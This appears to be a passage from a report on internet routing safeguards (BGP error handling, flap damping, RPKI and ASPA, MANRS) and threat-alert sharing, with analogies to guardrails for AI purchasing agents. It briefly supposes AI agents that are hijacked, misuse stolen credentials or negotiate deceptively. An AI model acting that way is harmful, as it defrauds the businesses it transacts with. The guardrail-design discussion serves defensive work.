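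PCCW could also have prevented the incident. Pakistan Telecom carried fewer than 1,000 blocks of addresses, so PCCW could have listed them and refused anything else. The Renesys slides *YouTube Hijacked* (2008) quote the head of Pakistan's telecoms regulator, who blamed a "malfunction" elsewhere. That was self-serving but partly true, since the block on YouTube could not have spread without a second company's mistake.

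An operator of AI agents that wants to avoid a supplier has a similar choice. It can refuse the orders in its own software, or it can publish a notice that the supplier is unsafe. Other operators' guardrails may then act on the notice for reasons unrelated to the first operator's.

### The malformed message of 20 May 2025

In this case the local rule was to close the connection when a faulty message arrived, as BGP had specified since 1989. Bortzmeyer (2015), in *RFC 7606*, calls this common sense, because a router that sends corrupt data can't be trusted.

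At about 07:00 UTC on 20 May, an otherwise ordinary route began to circulate with a defective attribute, a labelled field that travels with a route. The attribute, which contained only zeros, is meant to steer traffic inside a single network and shouldn't normally appear on the wider internet. In *BGP handling bug causes widespread internet routing instability*, benjojo (2025) searched the archives of the monitoring service bgp.tools and concluded that a carrier along the way, probably Starcloud or Hutchison, had added the attribute.

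Two reactions combined to cause the damage. Routers running Juniper's software kept their own connections open but forwarded the defective attribute. Routers running Arista's software responded to it by closing the connection, usually to a neighbour that had only passed it on. Many carriers that sell internet access use Juniper equipment, so a customer with Arista routers could lose its access altogether, for up to ten minutes by benjojo's estimate. Relay software at internet exchanges, where many networks interconnect, also forwarded the attribute.

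benjojo inferred from unusually frequent route changes just afterwards that about 100 networks had problems. The measured rate of messages reaching bgp.tools, normally 20,000 to 30,000 a second, rose to well over 150,000. One bad message can set off many valid ones because, when a connection closes, routers withdraw the routes they learned over it and announce replacements, then announce the originals again once the connection returns.

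Operators noticed the errors separately and were slow to discuss them. More than six hours after the first errors, Simon (2025), in *BGP malformed update/attribute list*, asked other network engineers whether they had seen them too. One replied that 11 of 12 connections to upstream providers had failed at two sites in Virginia, with errors in the logs from 07:01:51 to 07:08:08. Only the carrier that added the attribute could have stopped the incident for everyone, by removing it, but its identity was uncertain even afterwards. The other operators could change only their own routers.

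### Dropping the route instead of the connection

*Revised Error Handling for BGP UPDATE Messages* (Chen, Scudder and colleagues, 2015), the standard known as RFC 7606, had offered a remedy almost ten years earlier by replacing the old rule for most errors. Under that rule, one bad message could make a router lose a full set of internet routes, about a million in May 2025. Closing the connection also tends to affect networks that didn't cause the error. Routers forward many attributes they don't recognise without checking them, so the first router to detect an error may be several networks away from its source. By then other routers may have copied the message many times, and each copy can cause another connection to close.

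Huston (2023), in *Notes from NANOG 89*, adds that the fault repeats until someone removes the bad route. Each time the two routers reconnect, the neighbour sends all its routes again, including the bad one, and the connection closes.

RFC 7606 sets out four responses, from weakest to strongest:

| Response | What the router does | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute discard | Deletes the faulty attribute and keeps the route | The attribute has no effect on which route the router chooses |
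| Treat-as-withdraw | Removes the routes in the faulty message and keeps all the others | The fault is in an attribute that matters to the choice, such as the path |
| Disable one address family | Ignores all further routes of one type, such as IPv6, from that neighbour | The router can't tell which routes the message concerns |
| Session reset | Closes the connection | The router can't tell which routes the message concerns, and does not disable the address family instead |

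The main change is treat-as-withdraw, in which a router acts as if its neighbour had withdrawn the route in the message. The router loses one destination, or reaches it by a worse path, and keeps the rest. Ignoring the message would be unsafe because BGP routers send each other only changes, so a router that skipped an update would go on using the previous route, which might no longer work.

If routers inside one network treat the same message differently, this method can make traffic circle between them or vanish. Chen and colleagues expected this to be rare and less harmful than closing connections. Some errors still leave a router unable to tell which routes are affected. *NLRI Error handling* (2025), a draft from the IETF, which sets internet standards, proposes placing a separate list of those routes ahead of the part of the message that may be unreadable.

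There is also a case for the old rule of closing the connection because, as Herrin (2023) argued in *JunOS/FRR/Nokia et al BGP critical issue*, it forces an engineer to look into the fault. If distant routers silently work around a damaged route, the network that announced it may have great trouble finding out why some people can't reach it. RFC 7606 requires routers to log the whole malformed message, but this only partly answers Herrin, because the log stays with the operator that dropped the route rather than the one that needs the explanation. An AI operator that silently discards a partner's malformed alerts would create the same problem. It could instead reject only the malformed alert and tell the partner.

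Some routers still didn't follow the better rule years after it became a standard. In 2023, eight years after the standard was published, Juniper routers closed connections over an attribute in a route from a small Brazilian network. Tests that year found no such errors in Arista's software, but it failed on a different malformed attribute in 2025. Huston points out that no outside body tests routers exhaustively for compliance. Juniper's fix was still partial in 2025, because its routers tolerated a bad message but forwarded it to neighbours that it could disrupt.

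New safeguards can also trigger the old reaction of closing the connection. In October 2025, the faulty attribute was one designed to prevent route leaks. It should be four bytes long, but a wrongly set flag made routers read its length as 1,024. According to the Internet Association of Australia's *[OUTAGE] NSW-IX* (2025), the association's relay software passed the route to members of its exchanges, whose routers closed their connections. Qrator's *The case of mysterious BGP session resets caused by a malformed OTC attribute* (2025) found that other routers forwarded the error unchanged or corrected the flag, although the attribute's standard explicitly required them to treat the route as withdrawn.

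### Cloudflare, 22 January 2026

Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites from data centres around the world, used to route some traffic for its Bogotá data centre through Miami. After an upgrade made this unnecessary, engineers used an automated system to stop the Miami router from announcing Bogotá's addresses. *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026* (Herdes and Strickx, 2026) describes the effects of this change.

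In simplified form, the router's rule for announcing a route to outside networks had two conditions:

- The route is on the list of Bogotá addresses.
- The route is internal.

The rule announced a route only if it was on the list and was internal. Deleting the list was meant to leave the rule with nothing to announce, but the change also deleted the condition that a route be on the list, so the router announced every internal route. On Juniper's software, "internal" covers any route that one Cloudflare router learns from another, including routes that originally came from outside Cloudflare. These included Meta's routes, which Cloudflare had received as Meta's peer and shared among its own routers. The Miami router now offered them to Lumen, one of Cloudflare's providers.

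Conditions joined by "and" narrow a rule, so removing one widens it. The same mistake is easy to make with an agent's guardrail. For example, an agent may be allowed to send out a file if it is on a release list and was written inside the company. If someone deletes the release list to stop all sharing, the agent could instead become free to send out every internal document. A safer rule blocks the action if a condition is empty or missing.

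The leak began at 20:25 UTC and affected only IPv6, the newer of the internet's two address systems. It caused other networks to send traffic through Cloudflare that it should not have carried, which congested its link between Miami and Atlanta. Cloudflare's firewalls worked as designed, accepting only traffic for Cloudflare and its customers and discarding the rest, about 12 gigabits a second at the peak.

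Cloudflare's engineers began investigating 15 minutes into the leak. At 20:50, 10 minutes later, one of them reversed the change by hand and paused the automation on that router. Without the pause, the automation might have applied the faulty change again, because it stayed in the code repository for almost another hour. The networks that received the leaked routes could have refused them, and Herdes and Strickx want wider use of ASPA, a system of signed records that would let routers reject such paths automatically. *Beyond Their Intended Scope* (Madory, 2025) describes another leak, by a company that defends networks against floods of hostile traffic, which affected networks around the world.

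A month later, a similar slip hit Cloudflare's customers. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that a new clean-up program requested the address blocks awaiting deletion but left a value in the request empty, so the server returned every block customers had brought to the service. The program started deleting them all and withdrew about 1,100, a quarter of the total, in the 50 minutes before an engineer shut it down. The damage was limited because the program worked through the blocks gradually. Full recovery took about four more hours, partly because the program had also erased settings for some of the blocks. The change was part of a project to make Cloudflare's updates safer, and the company now plans a circuit breaker that would halt unusually large withdrawals.

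### Orange Spain, January 2024

Route origin validation is a defence against false routes like Pakistan Telecom's. The holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record of which network may announce it, and other networks can reject routes that contradict the record. Each network decides for itself whether to reject them, but all use the same records.

On 3 January 2024 an intruder controlled Orange Spain's account at RIPE NCC, which keeps the company's address records. APNIC's *Digging into the Orange España Hack* (2024) reports that a few changes that morning did little harm, but at about 14:20 UTC the intruder published records that assigned two very large blocks of Orange's addresses to an unrelated network. More than a thousand of Orange's genuine routes now contradicted the records, so carriers around the world rejected them. The number of Orange routes circulating globally fell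 from about 9,200 to 7,400. benjojo (2024) writes in *Signed but not secure* that most of the company's estimated nine million or more customers lost access to many websites for three to four hours.

The routes disappeared in stages because networks refresh their copies of the records at different times. Even at the worst point, nearly a third of the networks that bgp.tools observed still had a path to Orange. Some kept it because they didn't validate routes at all, and others because they connected directly to Orange's international network, which didn't apply the check to its Spanish subsidiary.

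Amazon's cloud service does validate routes, but it stayed connected too. A person familiar with the matter told benjojo that Amazon's system won't reject a route if doing so would shift a large amount of traffic, and that this exception had apparently never been triggered before. The exception worked well for Orange. Still, benjojo advises against copying it, because it is complicated and, without constant testing, might let a real hijack through at the worst moment.

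Orange's customers would have noticed the outage at once, but only Orange could correct its records, and it first had to regain access to its RIPE NCC account. RIPE NCC restored that access, and Orange's engineers began publishing correct records shortly before 18:00. Most networks then took about another hour to carry the routes again. In the meantime, any network could have overridden the false records in its own software, but that would have restored the path only for that network. RIPE NCC later required a second login step for all accounts.

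According to APNIC's article, the validation system no more caused the outage than a router would if someone stole its password. That is fair as a judgment about blame, but the system did determine how far the damage spread, because it let one account influence which routes carriers worldwide would accept.

### When many networks react alike

A network loses very little by rejecting a route that contradicts a signed record. If only one carrier had rejected Orange's routes, hardly anyone would have noticed. Orange became unreachable from much of the internet because many carriers rejected its routes within the same hour, each following a sensible rule without being able to see the combined effect. The connection closures in May 2025 followed the same pattern. Each router was protecting itself from a neighbour that seemed unreliable, but scores of networks doing this together caused far more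 disruption than the defective attribute could have caused by itself.

Stricter checks would have reduced the harm in the other two incidents. Pakistan Telecom's block spread because PCCW and others accepted a route too readily, and Cloudflare's leak spread partly for the same reason. In 2024 and 2025, narrower or slower reactions would have reduced the harm. Telling every operator to be more cautious is therefore poor advice unless it specifies what to be cautious about. PCCW's final response is a good model because it removed the routes that came from the company at fault without cutting off the networks behind it.

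The Orange outage is probably the closest warning for AI agents. If many marketplaces consulted one registry of trusted agents, a false entry could shut a company's agent out of all of them, and the company might be able to appeal only to the registry. Agents have no equivalent of the internet's second route through another network unless operators build one. If an established agent's registry entry suddenly changed, for instance, a marketplace could hold the agent's new orders for review and let existing ones finish. A hijacked agent would then keep some access for longer, which is the same risk benjojo sees in Amazon's exception.

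### What incident reports cannot show

Engineers write reports when something breaks, so the reports don't count the times the same safeguards worked. That means the four incidents can't give a failure rate, and adding more reports of this kind wouldn't change that. In October 2025, for example, Qrator's engineers assumed that some routers had correctly dropped the malformed route, but called this "fundamentally unobservable" because a dropped route leaves no trace further along.

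Case reports also can't show what would have happened otherwise. Without Cloudflare's firewalls, the misdirected traffic might have reached its destination slowly, or it might have congested the network further. Closing connections under the old BGP rule may sometimes have stopped a faulty router from corrupting its neighbours' routes, but in those cases there would be no outage to record. The size of the harm is often uncertain too. RIPE NCC could follow the false YouTube route from network to network, but its data couldn't show how many sites had their traffic diverted.

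The May 2025 mailing-list thread offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison. One operator kept all its connections that morning, while one of its customers lost connections to two providers, one of which also served the operator. The operator used Juniper routers and recalled enabling error tolerance on them, while the customer used Arista routers. This fits the case for RFC 7606, but the two networks may not have received identical messages, and the operator said only that the setting had possibly made the difference.

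## Measurement: how routing safeguards have performed

Large-scale route measurements cover ordinary days as well as outages, and they include counts of false alarms. They record the failure and the repair of one automated guardrail, route flap damping.

A route flaps when it keeps disappearing and coming back, often because of a faulty link. RIPE, a forum of network operators, wrote in 2006 that networks in the early 1990s passed each failure to the whole core of the internet, and that processing the changes sometimes crashed routers. In 1993, engineers developed damping, which makes a router temporarily ignore a route that changes too often. Each operator could choose whether to use it, and many did.

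### How damping works

A router with damping keeps a separate penalty for each block of addresses and each neighbour that announces it. Every time the neighbour's route to the block changes, the router adds a fixed amount to the penalty. Between changes the penalty decays exponentially, by a formula that Mao, Govindan and colleagues (2002), in *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence*, write as:

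p(t′) = p(t) × e^(−λ(t′ − t))

Here p is the penalty, t and t′ are an earlier and a later time, and λ sets the speed of decay, which engineers usually express as a half-life. On Cisco's routers the default half-life was 15 minutes. A withdrawal added 1,000 to the penalty, a change of path added 500, and a re-announcement added nothing. Once the penalty passed 2,000, the suppression threshold, the router stopped using the route. It resumed using the route when the penalty fell below 750, the reuse threshold, or after an hour at most.

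Suppose a neighbour withdraws a route three times, two minutes apart, and restores it each time. The penalty reaches 1,000, then 1,912, then 2,743, and the router ignores the route for the next 28 minutes. This is sensible if the link keeps failing, but Mao and colleagues showed that a single failure can produce enough route changes to trigger the same response.

### One failure, counted four times

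In their example, five networks all connect to one another. Network 1 has the link to the destination, and an outside network, X, can reach the destination only through network 5. When network 1 loses its link, it withdraws the route. Network 5 still has stored routes through networks 2, 3 and 4. These also depended on network 1, but network 5 cannot detect that they no longer work, so it tries them one after another and sends X an update each time.

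| What network 5 tells X | Added to X's penalty |
|---|---|
| The path is now 5-2-1 | 500 |
| The path is now 5-2-3-1 | 500 |
| The path is now 5-3-4-2-1 | 500 |
| The route is withdrawn | 1,000 |

The messages arrive over about a minute, so the penalty decays slightly and ends just under 2,500, well over the threshold. When network 1 repairs its link, network 5 has a working route again almost at once, but X keeps suppressing it. Mao and colleagues put the delay at 15 minutes or more. By the decay formula, the penalty takes about 26 minutes to fall from 2,500 to 750, even though the route failed only once. RIPE advised at the time never to suppress a route before its fourth flap, but that made no difference here because X had counted four.

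In simulations of larger groups, the delay rose to the one-hour maximum, compared with less than 30 seconds when damping was off. The networks inside the group kept a usable route through their direct links to network 1, but the networks attached to them lost theirs. The simulations left out routing policies, which limit how many alternatives a real network explores, so an hour is closer to a worst case than a typical one. Still, in recorded traffic, Mao and colleagues often found the kind of flapping that can cause long delays.

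X made the same mistake as a monitor that counts forwarded copies of an alert as independent observations. A guardrail that counts suspicious payments could also make this mistake. The payment provider's guardrail did so when the dental clinics' agent replaced one cancelled order with five new ones. An agent with more alternatives produces more activity after a single failure, which makes it look more suspicious.

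### Shared settings, retreat and return

Damping also had a coordination problem that operators noticed much earlier. Router makers shipped different default settings, so one network might suppress a route that the next network still used, and traffic could move to a backup path for no obvious reason. Operators agreed on common settings through RIPE and revised them several times up to 2001. This made suppression more predictable among networks that followed the advice, but a poor common setting can affect every network that uses it. According to RIPE's 2006 review, even the recommended values could suppress a route after one withdrawal. In one measured case, a single withdrawal had turned into 41 updates a few networks away.

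The review advised operators to switch damping off because "the cure has become worse than the disease". Routers had become fast enough to cope with the flapping, while damping's side effects affected operators' customers and anyone trying to reach them. Mao and colleagues had proposed a more selective version that ignored the increasingly worse paths a router tries after a failure. Four years later, RIPE reported that operators had shown no desire for it and router makers had not built it.

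Damping came back through a much simpler change, a higher threshold. Pelsser, Bush and colleagues (2014), in *Making Route Flap Damping Usable*, the standard known as RFC 7196, drew on a week of real traffic at one router in 2010. Just 3% of address blocks accounted for 36% of the updates, so a rule aimed at the worst offenders could leave nearly everyone else alone. The experiment compared what different thresholds would have done:

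| Suppression threshold | Blocks suppressed at some point | Reduction in updates |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (old default) | 13.2% | 47% |
| 6,000 | 1.3% | 19% |
| 12,000 | 0.2% | 11% |
| 20,000 | 0.1% | 7% |

RIPE, which changed its advice in 2013 based on the same work, gives the first figure as 14%. The old default had cut update traffic nearly in half by suppressing roughly one block in seven, many of them well behaved. A threshold of 6,000 keeps about two-fifths of that saving while suppressing a tenth as many blocks. Pelsser and colleagues recommend at least 6,000, as does RIPE, and suggest at least 12,000 for cautious operators. The single failure in the five-network example would stay far below both values. The withdrawal that became 41 updates might still exceed both, since 41 path changes in quick succession would add about 20,000.

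Pelsser and colleagues told router makers to leave the old defaults in place to avoid disrupting networks that already relied on them. An operator who turns damping on without changing the defaults may therefore still get the harmful setting. The researchers also suggested a test mode in which the router calculates penalties without suppressing anything. At any threshold, an attacker can fake flapping to get a victim's addresses suppressed, though a higher threshold makes this slightly harder.

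Data from one router over one week is weak evidence for the exact numbers, but the method would suit any guardrail that reacts to bursts of activity. An operator could run the guardrail in test mode on real agent traffic and count how many harmless customers each threshold would have stopped before enabling blocking.

### Checking who may announce an address

Damping judges a route by its behaviour, whereas route origin validation compares it with a signed record. The holder of a block of addresses publishes a record that identifies the block, the network allowed to announce it and the smallest piece that network may announce separately. Software called a validator downloads these records, checks the signatures and passes the contents to a network's routers. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Next Hop*, describe how a router then classifies each route:

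1. The router looks for records that cover the announced block. If it finds none, the route is unknown, and networks generally accept it.
2. If a covering record names the announcing network and permits a piece of that size, the route is valid.
3. If records cover the block but none of them matches, the route is invalid. The operator's own policy decides whether to reject it, rank it lower or use it anyway.

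If a record had allowed YouTube to announce its block of 1,024 addresses only as a whole, Pakistan Telecom's 2008 announcement of 256 of them would have been invalid because it came from the wrong network. YouTube's emergency correction, which announced the same 256 addresses, would also have been invalid because it covered only part of the block. A record therefore has to authorize in advance any announcement its owner might need to make in an emergency.

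Publishing a record takes little effort and protects the publisher's addresses wherever other networks validate. Validating is riskier, because if someone else's record is wrong, the validating network's customers lose access to a legitimate destination and blame their provider. Much of the benefit of validating also goes to address holders elsewhere. Du, Testart and colleagues (2022) add in *Mind Your MANRS* that a hijack more often harms a provider's customer than the provider. *Routing security in APAC* (2026), from APNIC, the address registry for Asia and the Pacific, reports that networks publish records first and often put off validating for fear of dropping legitimate traffic.

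That fear has some basis. The Internet Society's *Demystifying RPKI-Invalid Prefixes* attributes more than 96% of the invalid IPv4 blocks in current routing tables to misconfigurations. A snapshot like this overstates the share caused by mistakes, because a neglected mistake can stay in the tables for months while a hijack may end within an hour. Rejecting an invalid route often does little harm. Of 3,838 invalid IPv6 blocks that Tian and colleagues examined on 30 June 2026, two-thirds lay inside a larger block that the same network announced without conflict, so traffic could still arrive, though perhaps by a worse path.

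### What the records have achieved

Publication has grown quickly. Records first covered a majority of IPv4 routes in May 2024, according to Madory's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (2024). Coverage had reached 67% by late July 2026, according to a count by the carrier Hurricane Electric cited in Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes, But Four Attack Classes Slip Right Past*. *ru-RPKI-ready* (2025), a study of the blocks still without records, had expected the next half of adoption to be harder, in large part because of non-technical obstacles. China's coverage had stayed low through years of networks deciding individually whether to publish, but it then rose from 4% to 81% between April and July 2026. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* credits the national registry, which had the authority to act for many networks and published records for the country's main carriers in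 bulk.

Far fewer networks validate. To find out which ones do, Li, Xu and colleagues (*RScope*, 2026) announced addresses from their own network and published a record that contradicted the announcement, but showed the record to only one validator at a time. A network that then lost contact with theirs was relying on that validator, either directly or through a provider. Of 21,827 networks measured since May 2025, 2,942 (13%) had this protection and 1,127 (5%) validated for themselves. Smaller networks overwhelmingly depended on their providers. In one test, 94 networks lost contact at once because Comcast had filtered the route for all of them.

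This concentration explains how a few validators can have a large effect. Kentik finds that invalid routes now rarely spread to more than a third of the internet, because many major carriers reject them. Pakistan Telecom's false route reached about twice that share in 2008, although one incident is a weak baseline. Tian and colleagues traced where traffic went, using 169.5 million probes from 1,811 networks between April and July 2026. Fewer than 10% of probes went exclusively towards the invalid origin when an acceptable alternative route existed, compared with about a quarter when there was no alternative. Some networks evidently keep an invalid route when rejecting it would mean losing the destination.

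Partial adoption can also hide a hijack from its victims. Suppose a small network's provider validates routes and discards a false one. The small network never receives it and appears safe, but its traffic may later cross a third network that doesn't validate, has accepted the false route and sends the traffic to the hijacker. *Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) modelled the whole internet and estimated that such a hidden diversion would succeed 14.1% of the time. It also identified 318 probable cases over two months in 2025, some of which looked like careless engineering rather than attacks. These hijacks would also be possible without validation, but validation removes the warning that a false route in the victim's own tables would have given.

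The same could happen with shared guardrails for agents. If a marketplace silently blocks a fraudulent supplier's agent, a buyer there may never learn that the supplier exists, and may then pay a subcontractor that deals with that supplier elsewhere. Telling buyers about blocked suppliers would give them the warning that silent blocking removes.

Networks that validate also depend on a few shared components. Just over half of those that Li and colleagues studied relied on a single validator server, although the standards recommend several. *The Fault in Our Drafts* (2026) cites a measurement in which one program, Routinator, accounted for 72% of validators. A serious bug in that program could therefore affect most validating networks at once, even if their operators are independent.

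### Checking the path

Origin validation checks only the last network in a route's path, so a forged route passes if its path ends with the rightful network's number. In an experiment in *Instantiating the Knowledge Plane* (2026), an AI agent running GPT-5.5 and acting for a network declined a misleading route for a similar reason. It explained that the records showed who could originate the addresses but not whether the network offering the route had permission to carry the owner's traffic.

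Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) addresses this gap. Each network publishes a signed list of its providers, and other networks use the lists to check the shape of a route's path. A legitimate path goes up from customers to providers, may cross one link between peers, and then goes down from providers to customers. Routes that follow the Gao-Rexford export condition have this shape, so outsiders can use ASPA to detect many breaches of the condition without seeing any network's private rules.

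APNIC (2026) illustrates the check with a network 2 that buys service from networks 1 and 3. Network 2 learns a route from network 1 and mistakenly passes it to network 3. A route arriving from a customer should have climbed from customer to provider at every step. Network 1 lists only network 5 as a provider, so the step from 1 to 2 was not a climb, and network 3 can reject the route. If network 3 doesn't check, its customer, network 4, can still reject the route, because network 1's list rules out a climb from 1 to 2, network 3's list rules out a descent from 2 to 3, and no legitimate path contains both steps.

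The same check catches an attacker who claims a direct link to network 1, because network 1 doesn't list the attacker as a provider. The attacker could insert one of network 1's real providers into the forged path, but the longer path would attract less traffic, and this works only if that provider hasn't published its own list.

As with origin records, a network protects itself by publishing a list of its providers, but checking routes against other networks' lists exposes it to their mistakes. The most likely mistake is an incomplete list. Bruijnzeels (2026), of RIPE NCC, warned that operators will forget some of their providers and that "this becomes problematic when people start validating". Omissions can build up unnoticed until other networks turn the check on, and then cut off legitimate routes. A registry could suggest providers from observed routes, but some of those routes are false.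 Errors in a list of approved partners for AI agents would also go unnoticed until someone enforced it, which is another reason to run a check in test mode first.

The number of networks with published lists rose from 87 to 556 during 2025, about 0.5% of all networks, according to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026). Ipregistry reports that Hurricane Electric's count had reached 2.5% by July 2026. Three of the five regional registries then supported ASPA, and the other two expected to by the end of the year. APNIC describes the amount of actual checking as low, so ASPA's effect on route leaks is still a prediction based on its design. In June 2026, RIPE NCC's *ASPA objects close to expiry* (2026) disclosed that a software bug at the registry had left 287 lists close to expiry, though staff renewed them in time.

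### What voluntary norms have changed

Network operators launched Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security (MANRS) in 2014 to encourage one another to adopt routing safeguards. An internet provider that joins must check its customers' route announcements, keep its contact details current and register the routes it intends to announce. Blocking outgoing traffic with forged source addresses is optional for internet providers but mandatory for cloud and content networks, which join a separate programme. Members pay for the filtering and record-keeping, while other networks get much of the protection.

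Du and colleagues were the first to study independently whether members keep these promises. They compared the routes each network announced or passed on with the public records, and found that in May 2022, 95% of members met the registration rule and more than 83% met the filtering rule. Among small networks, 60% of members announced only routes with valid origin records, compared with 25% of non-members. On the older, unsigned registries, large members did worse than large non-members, possibly because the members had stopped maintaining their entries.

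These comparisons can't show how much membership changed behaviour, because careful networks may be the ones that join. Organisations also choose which of their networks to enrol, and 30% had left some out. Evidence on the optional rule is weaker still. Du and colleagues cite a 2019 study that found no sign that members were better than non-members at blocking forged source addresses. *Martians Among Us* (2025) found that 6,922 networks had forwarded packets in 2023 with reserved addresses, which should never cross the public internet. Of those networks, 359 were members.

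Enforcement was light when Du and colleagues wrote. Members received private monthly reports on their conformance, but MANRS did not publish the names of those that fell short, so customers couldn't tell which members kept the rules. In a survey that MANRS (2026) describes, members asked for clearer requirements and stronger auditing rather than a higher standard, and a working group has begun a review. MANRS had more than 1,300 participants by June 2026, but monthly growth had flattened.

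MANRS's *Recap* (2025) makes the boldest claim for the norms, that routing security incidents fell 53% over two years. Origin records also spread during those years, so the fall can't be credited to MANRS alone. Kentik observes that no major leak has involved a Chinese telecom company since China Telecom joined MANRS in late 2020. The norms may have helped, or the company may have already decided to improve and joined as part of that decision.

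Voluntary norms have not been enough to secure routing as a whole. They have worked best for actions that are easy and protect the network that takes them, such as publishing records, though even there China's progress depended on a national registry. Most networks have not taken actions that put them at risk for the benefit of others, and protection in those cases depends on the large carriers that validate routes for many customers.

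Marketplaces and payment companies could hold a similar position among AI agents, since one check there would cover thousands of buyers and sellers. But they earn fees on the deals they would have to refuse, so they may need outside pressure to run such a check. In routing, MANRS plans to create that pressure with a programme that would help large companies demand these safeguards from their connectivity providers.

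## Field record: security teams that share threat alerts

Security teams share alerts by choice, unlike networks, which have to exchange routes for traffic to move. Attackers often use the same tools and servers against many targets, so what one victim learns can protect the next. Security teams call this information threat intelligence, and each searchable trace in it, such as the address of an attacker's server, is an indicator. A feed is a continuing supply of indicators from one source.

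### One alert from end to end

*A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical intrusion. An employee opens an emailed PDF, and a script inside it downloads malware. The malware contacts the attacker's server, scans the company's network, breaks into a database through a known flaw and sends out gigabytes of data. Three security tools each detect part of the intrusion. One flags the PDF, another flags the traffic to the attacker's server, and a third logs the scanning.

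An analyst has to sort these records because they are full of details that would be useless or dangerous to share. The analyst keeps the address of the attacker's server but removes the names of the company's own machines, which would help nobody else and could reveal how its network is laid out. This step is hard to automate because an attacker's machine and a victim's machine can have names of the same form. The analyst also removes the employee's email address and labels the attacker's methods using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques.

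The analyst then writes up the findings in a format that other organisations' software can read. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing cyber threat intelligence*, describe Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX) as the de facto standard. In its current version, an alert about the attacker's server could contain these fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| id | A unique identifier for the alert |
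| created_by_ref | The organisation that wrote it |
| pattern | What to search for, here any traffic to the attacker's server |
| valid_from and valid_until | The period in which the author expects the address to be dangerous |
| confidence | How sure the author is, from 0 to 100 |
| object_marking_refs | Restrictions on passing the alert on |
| revoked | Whether the author has withdrawn it |

Of these, only the identifier, the pattern and the start date are required, so a valid alert can lack an author, an expiry date and any measure of confidence. Recipients can use the identifier to recognise forwarded copies.

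The restrictions usually come from the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels for how far information may be shared. Red limits an alert to the named recipients. Amber lets a recipient share it inside their organisation and with clients who need to know, and a stricter form of amber excludes the clients. Green allows sharing within the wider security community, and clear sets no limit. The colours don't indicate urgency. The protocol relies on trust, because a label cannot stop a recipient from forwarding the alert.

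The company can send the alert using a protocol called TAXII. It uploads the alert to a collection on a server, and its partners' software downloads whatever is new. Many organisations use MISP, an open-source platform that each can run itself and synchronise with chosen partners. Jin and colleagues note that a TAXII server cannot offer both the old and the new version of STIX, which makes compatibility a problem because many providers still use the old one.

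Federal agencies handle the alerts they receive in different ways, according to a joint review by US inspectors general (DOJ OIG, 2025). The Energy Department's software automatically downloads alerts and redistributes them across the department. Treasury staff review the indicators first, then import the useful ones into a monitoring tool and search past records for matches. In the PDF case, such a search might show that one of the recipient's machines contacted the attacker's server last week, revealing a break-in that its other tools had missed.

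Most of the work of sharing an alert happens before it leaves the sender's company. When Vasan and colleagues surveyed 18 practitioners at five organisations, 13 relied on manual analysis and 15 on scripts, while only three used language models. Seventeen worried about exposing private information. The sample is small, but it suggests that the sender's side is the slow part of a process often described as automated. Language models may help. In the researchers' tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2 could all convert an analyst's findings to the STIX format without losing any. But they recovered only a fraction of the indicators from raw evidence, so an analyst still has to check the results.

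An alert about an AI agent's behavior would be harder to write than one about a malicious file. A file's fingerprint is the same on every computer, but whether an agent "negotiates deceptively" may depend on the counterparty and the wording of a message. An alert that an agent's signing key has been stolen would fit the existing formats much better.

### When a login stops being safe

Organisations already have a standard way to send each other threat alerts. Suppose an employee signs in to an outside payroll service through the employer's identity provider, the system that confirms who people are, for a session that may last hours. If a thief takes the employee's laptop, the employer can disable the account, but the payroll service may keep the session open because it hasn't been notified.

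The Shared Signals Framework lets the identity provider tell it. OpenID Foundation (2025), the standards body responsible, approved the final version in September 2025 together with two vocabularies of events. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) covers changes to sessions, and Risk Incident Sharing and Coordination (RISC) covers changes to accounts. Tulshibagwale (2025), in *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications!*, outlines the mechanism, which works like this in the payroll case:

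1. The identity provider and the payroll service set up a stream. They agree on the types of event it will carry, the users it will cover and the method of delivery.
2. When the employer disables the account, the identity provider sends a security event token, a short signed message stating that the session is no longer valid.
3. The payroll service checks the signature, finds the session and applies its own policy, which would normally be to end the session.

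The two sides can also send test messages to check that the stream still works, because a broken stream looks the same as a day without alerts.

These signals avoid some of the weaknesses of threat alerts. The organisation that controls the account usually sends them, so the receiver has less reason to doubt them, and each message concerns one identified user or session. The design also includes corrections. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Shared Signals Working Group* page, the aims include helping providers restore accounts after a compromise, and RISC has an event for an account that is safe to use again.

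*Why CAEP matters now* (Tulshibagwale, 2025) lists Google, Apple, IBM and Okta among the adopters. Tulshibagwale's company sells products based on the standards, and the list doesn't show how often the signals stop an intruder. The companies are also still settling how their products should work together. In September 2026, the working group decided to revise the interoperability profile and restart its review, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026).

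The use of CAEP with AI agents appears to be still under discussion. The OpenID Foundation's *Call notes* (2025) record the working group discussing "agentic bindings" for CAEP, including how to give agents an identity when they first register. The basic message would suit agents well. If someone stole the credentials of the dental clinics' purchasing agent, one signal could prompt the marketplace and the payment provider to end the agent's sessions. The signal would not reverse orders the thief had already placed or help against an agent that misbehaves with valid credentials.

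### Ten million indicators, mostly from one partner

The US government has run an automated exchange of threat alerts since 2016. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) operates Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), which is free and voluntary. Participants send indicators to CISA, where software looks for personal data and refers possible cases to a person. CISA then removes the sender's name and distributes the indicators to the other participants in real time. The Homeland Security inspector general has reviewed the programme repeatedly. The latest review, DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), gives these figures:

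| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
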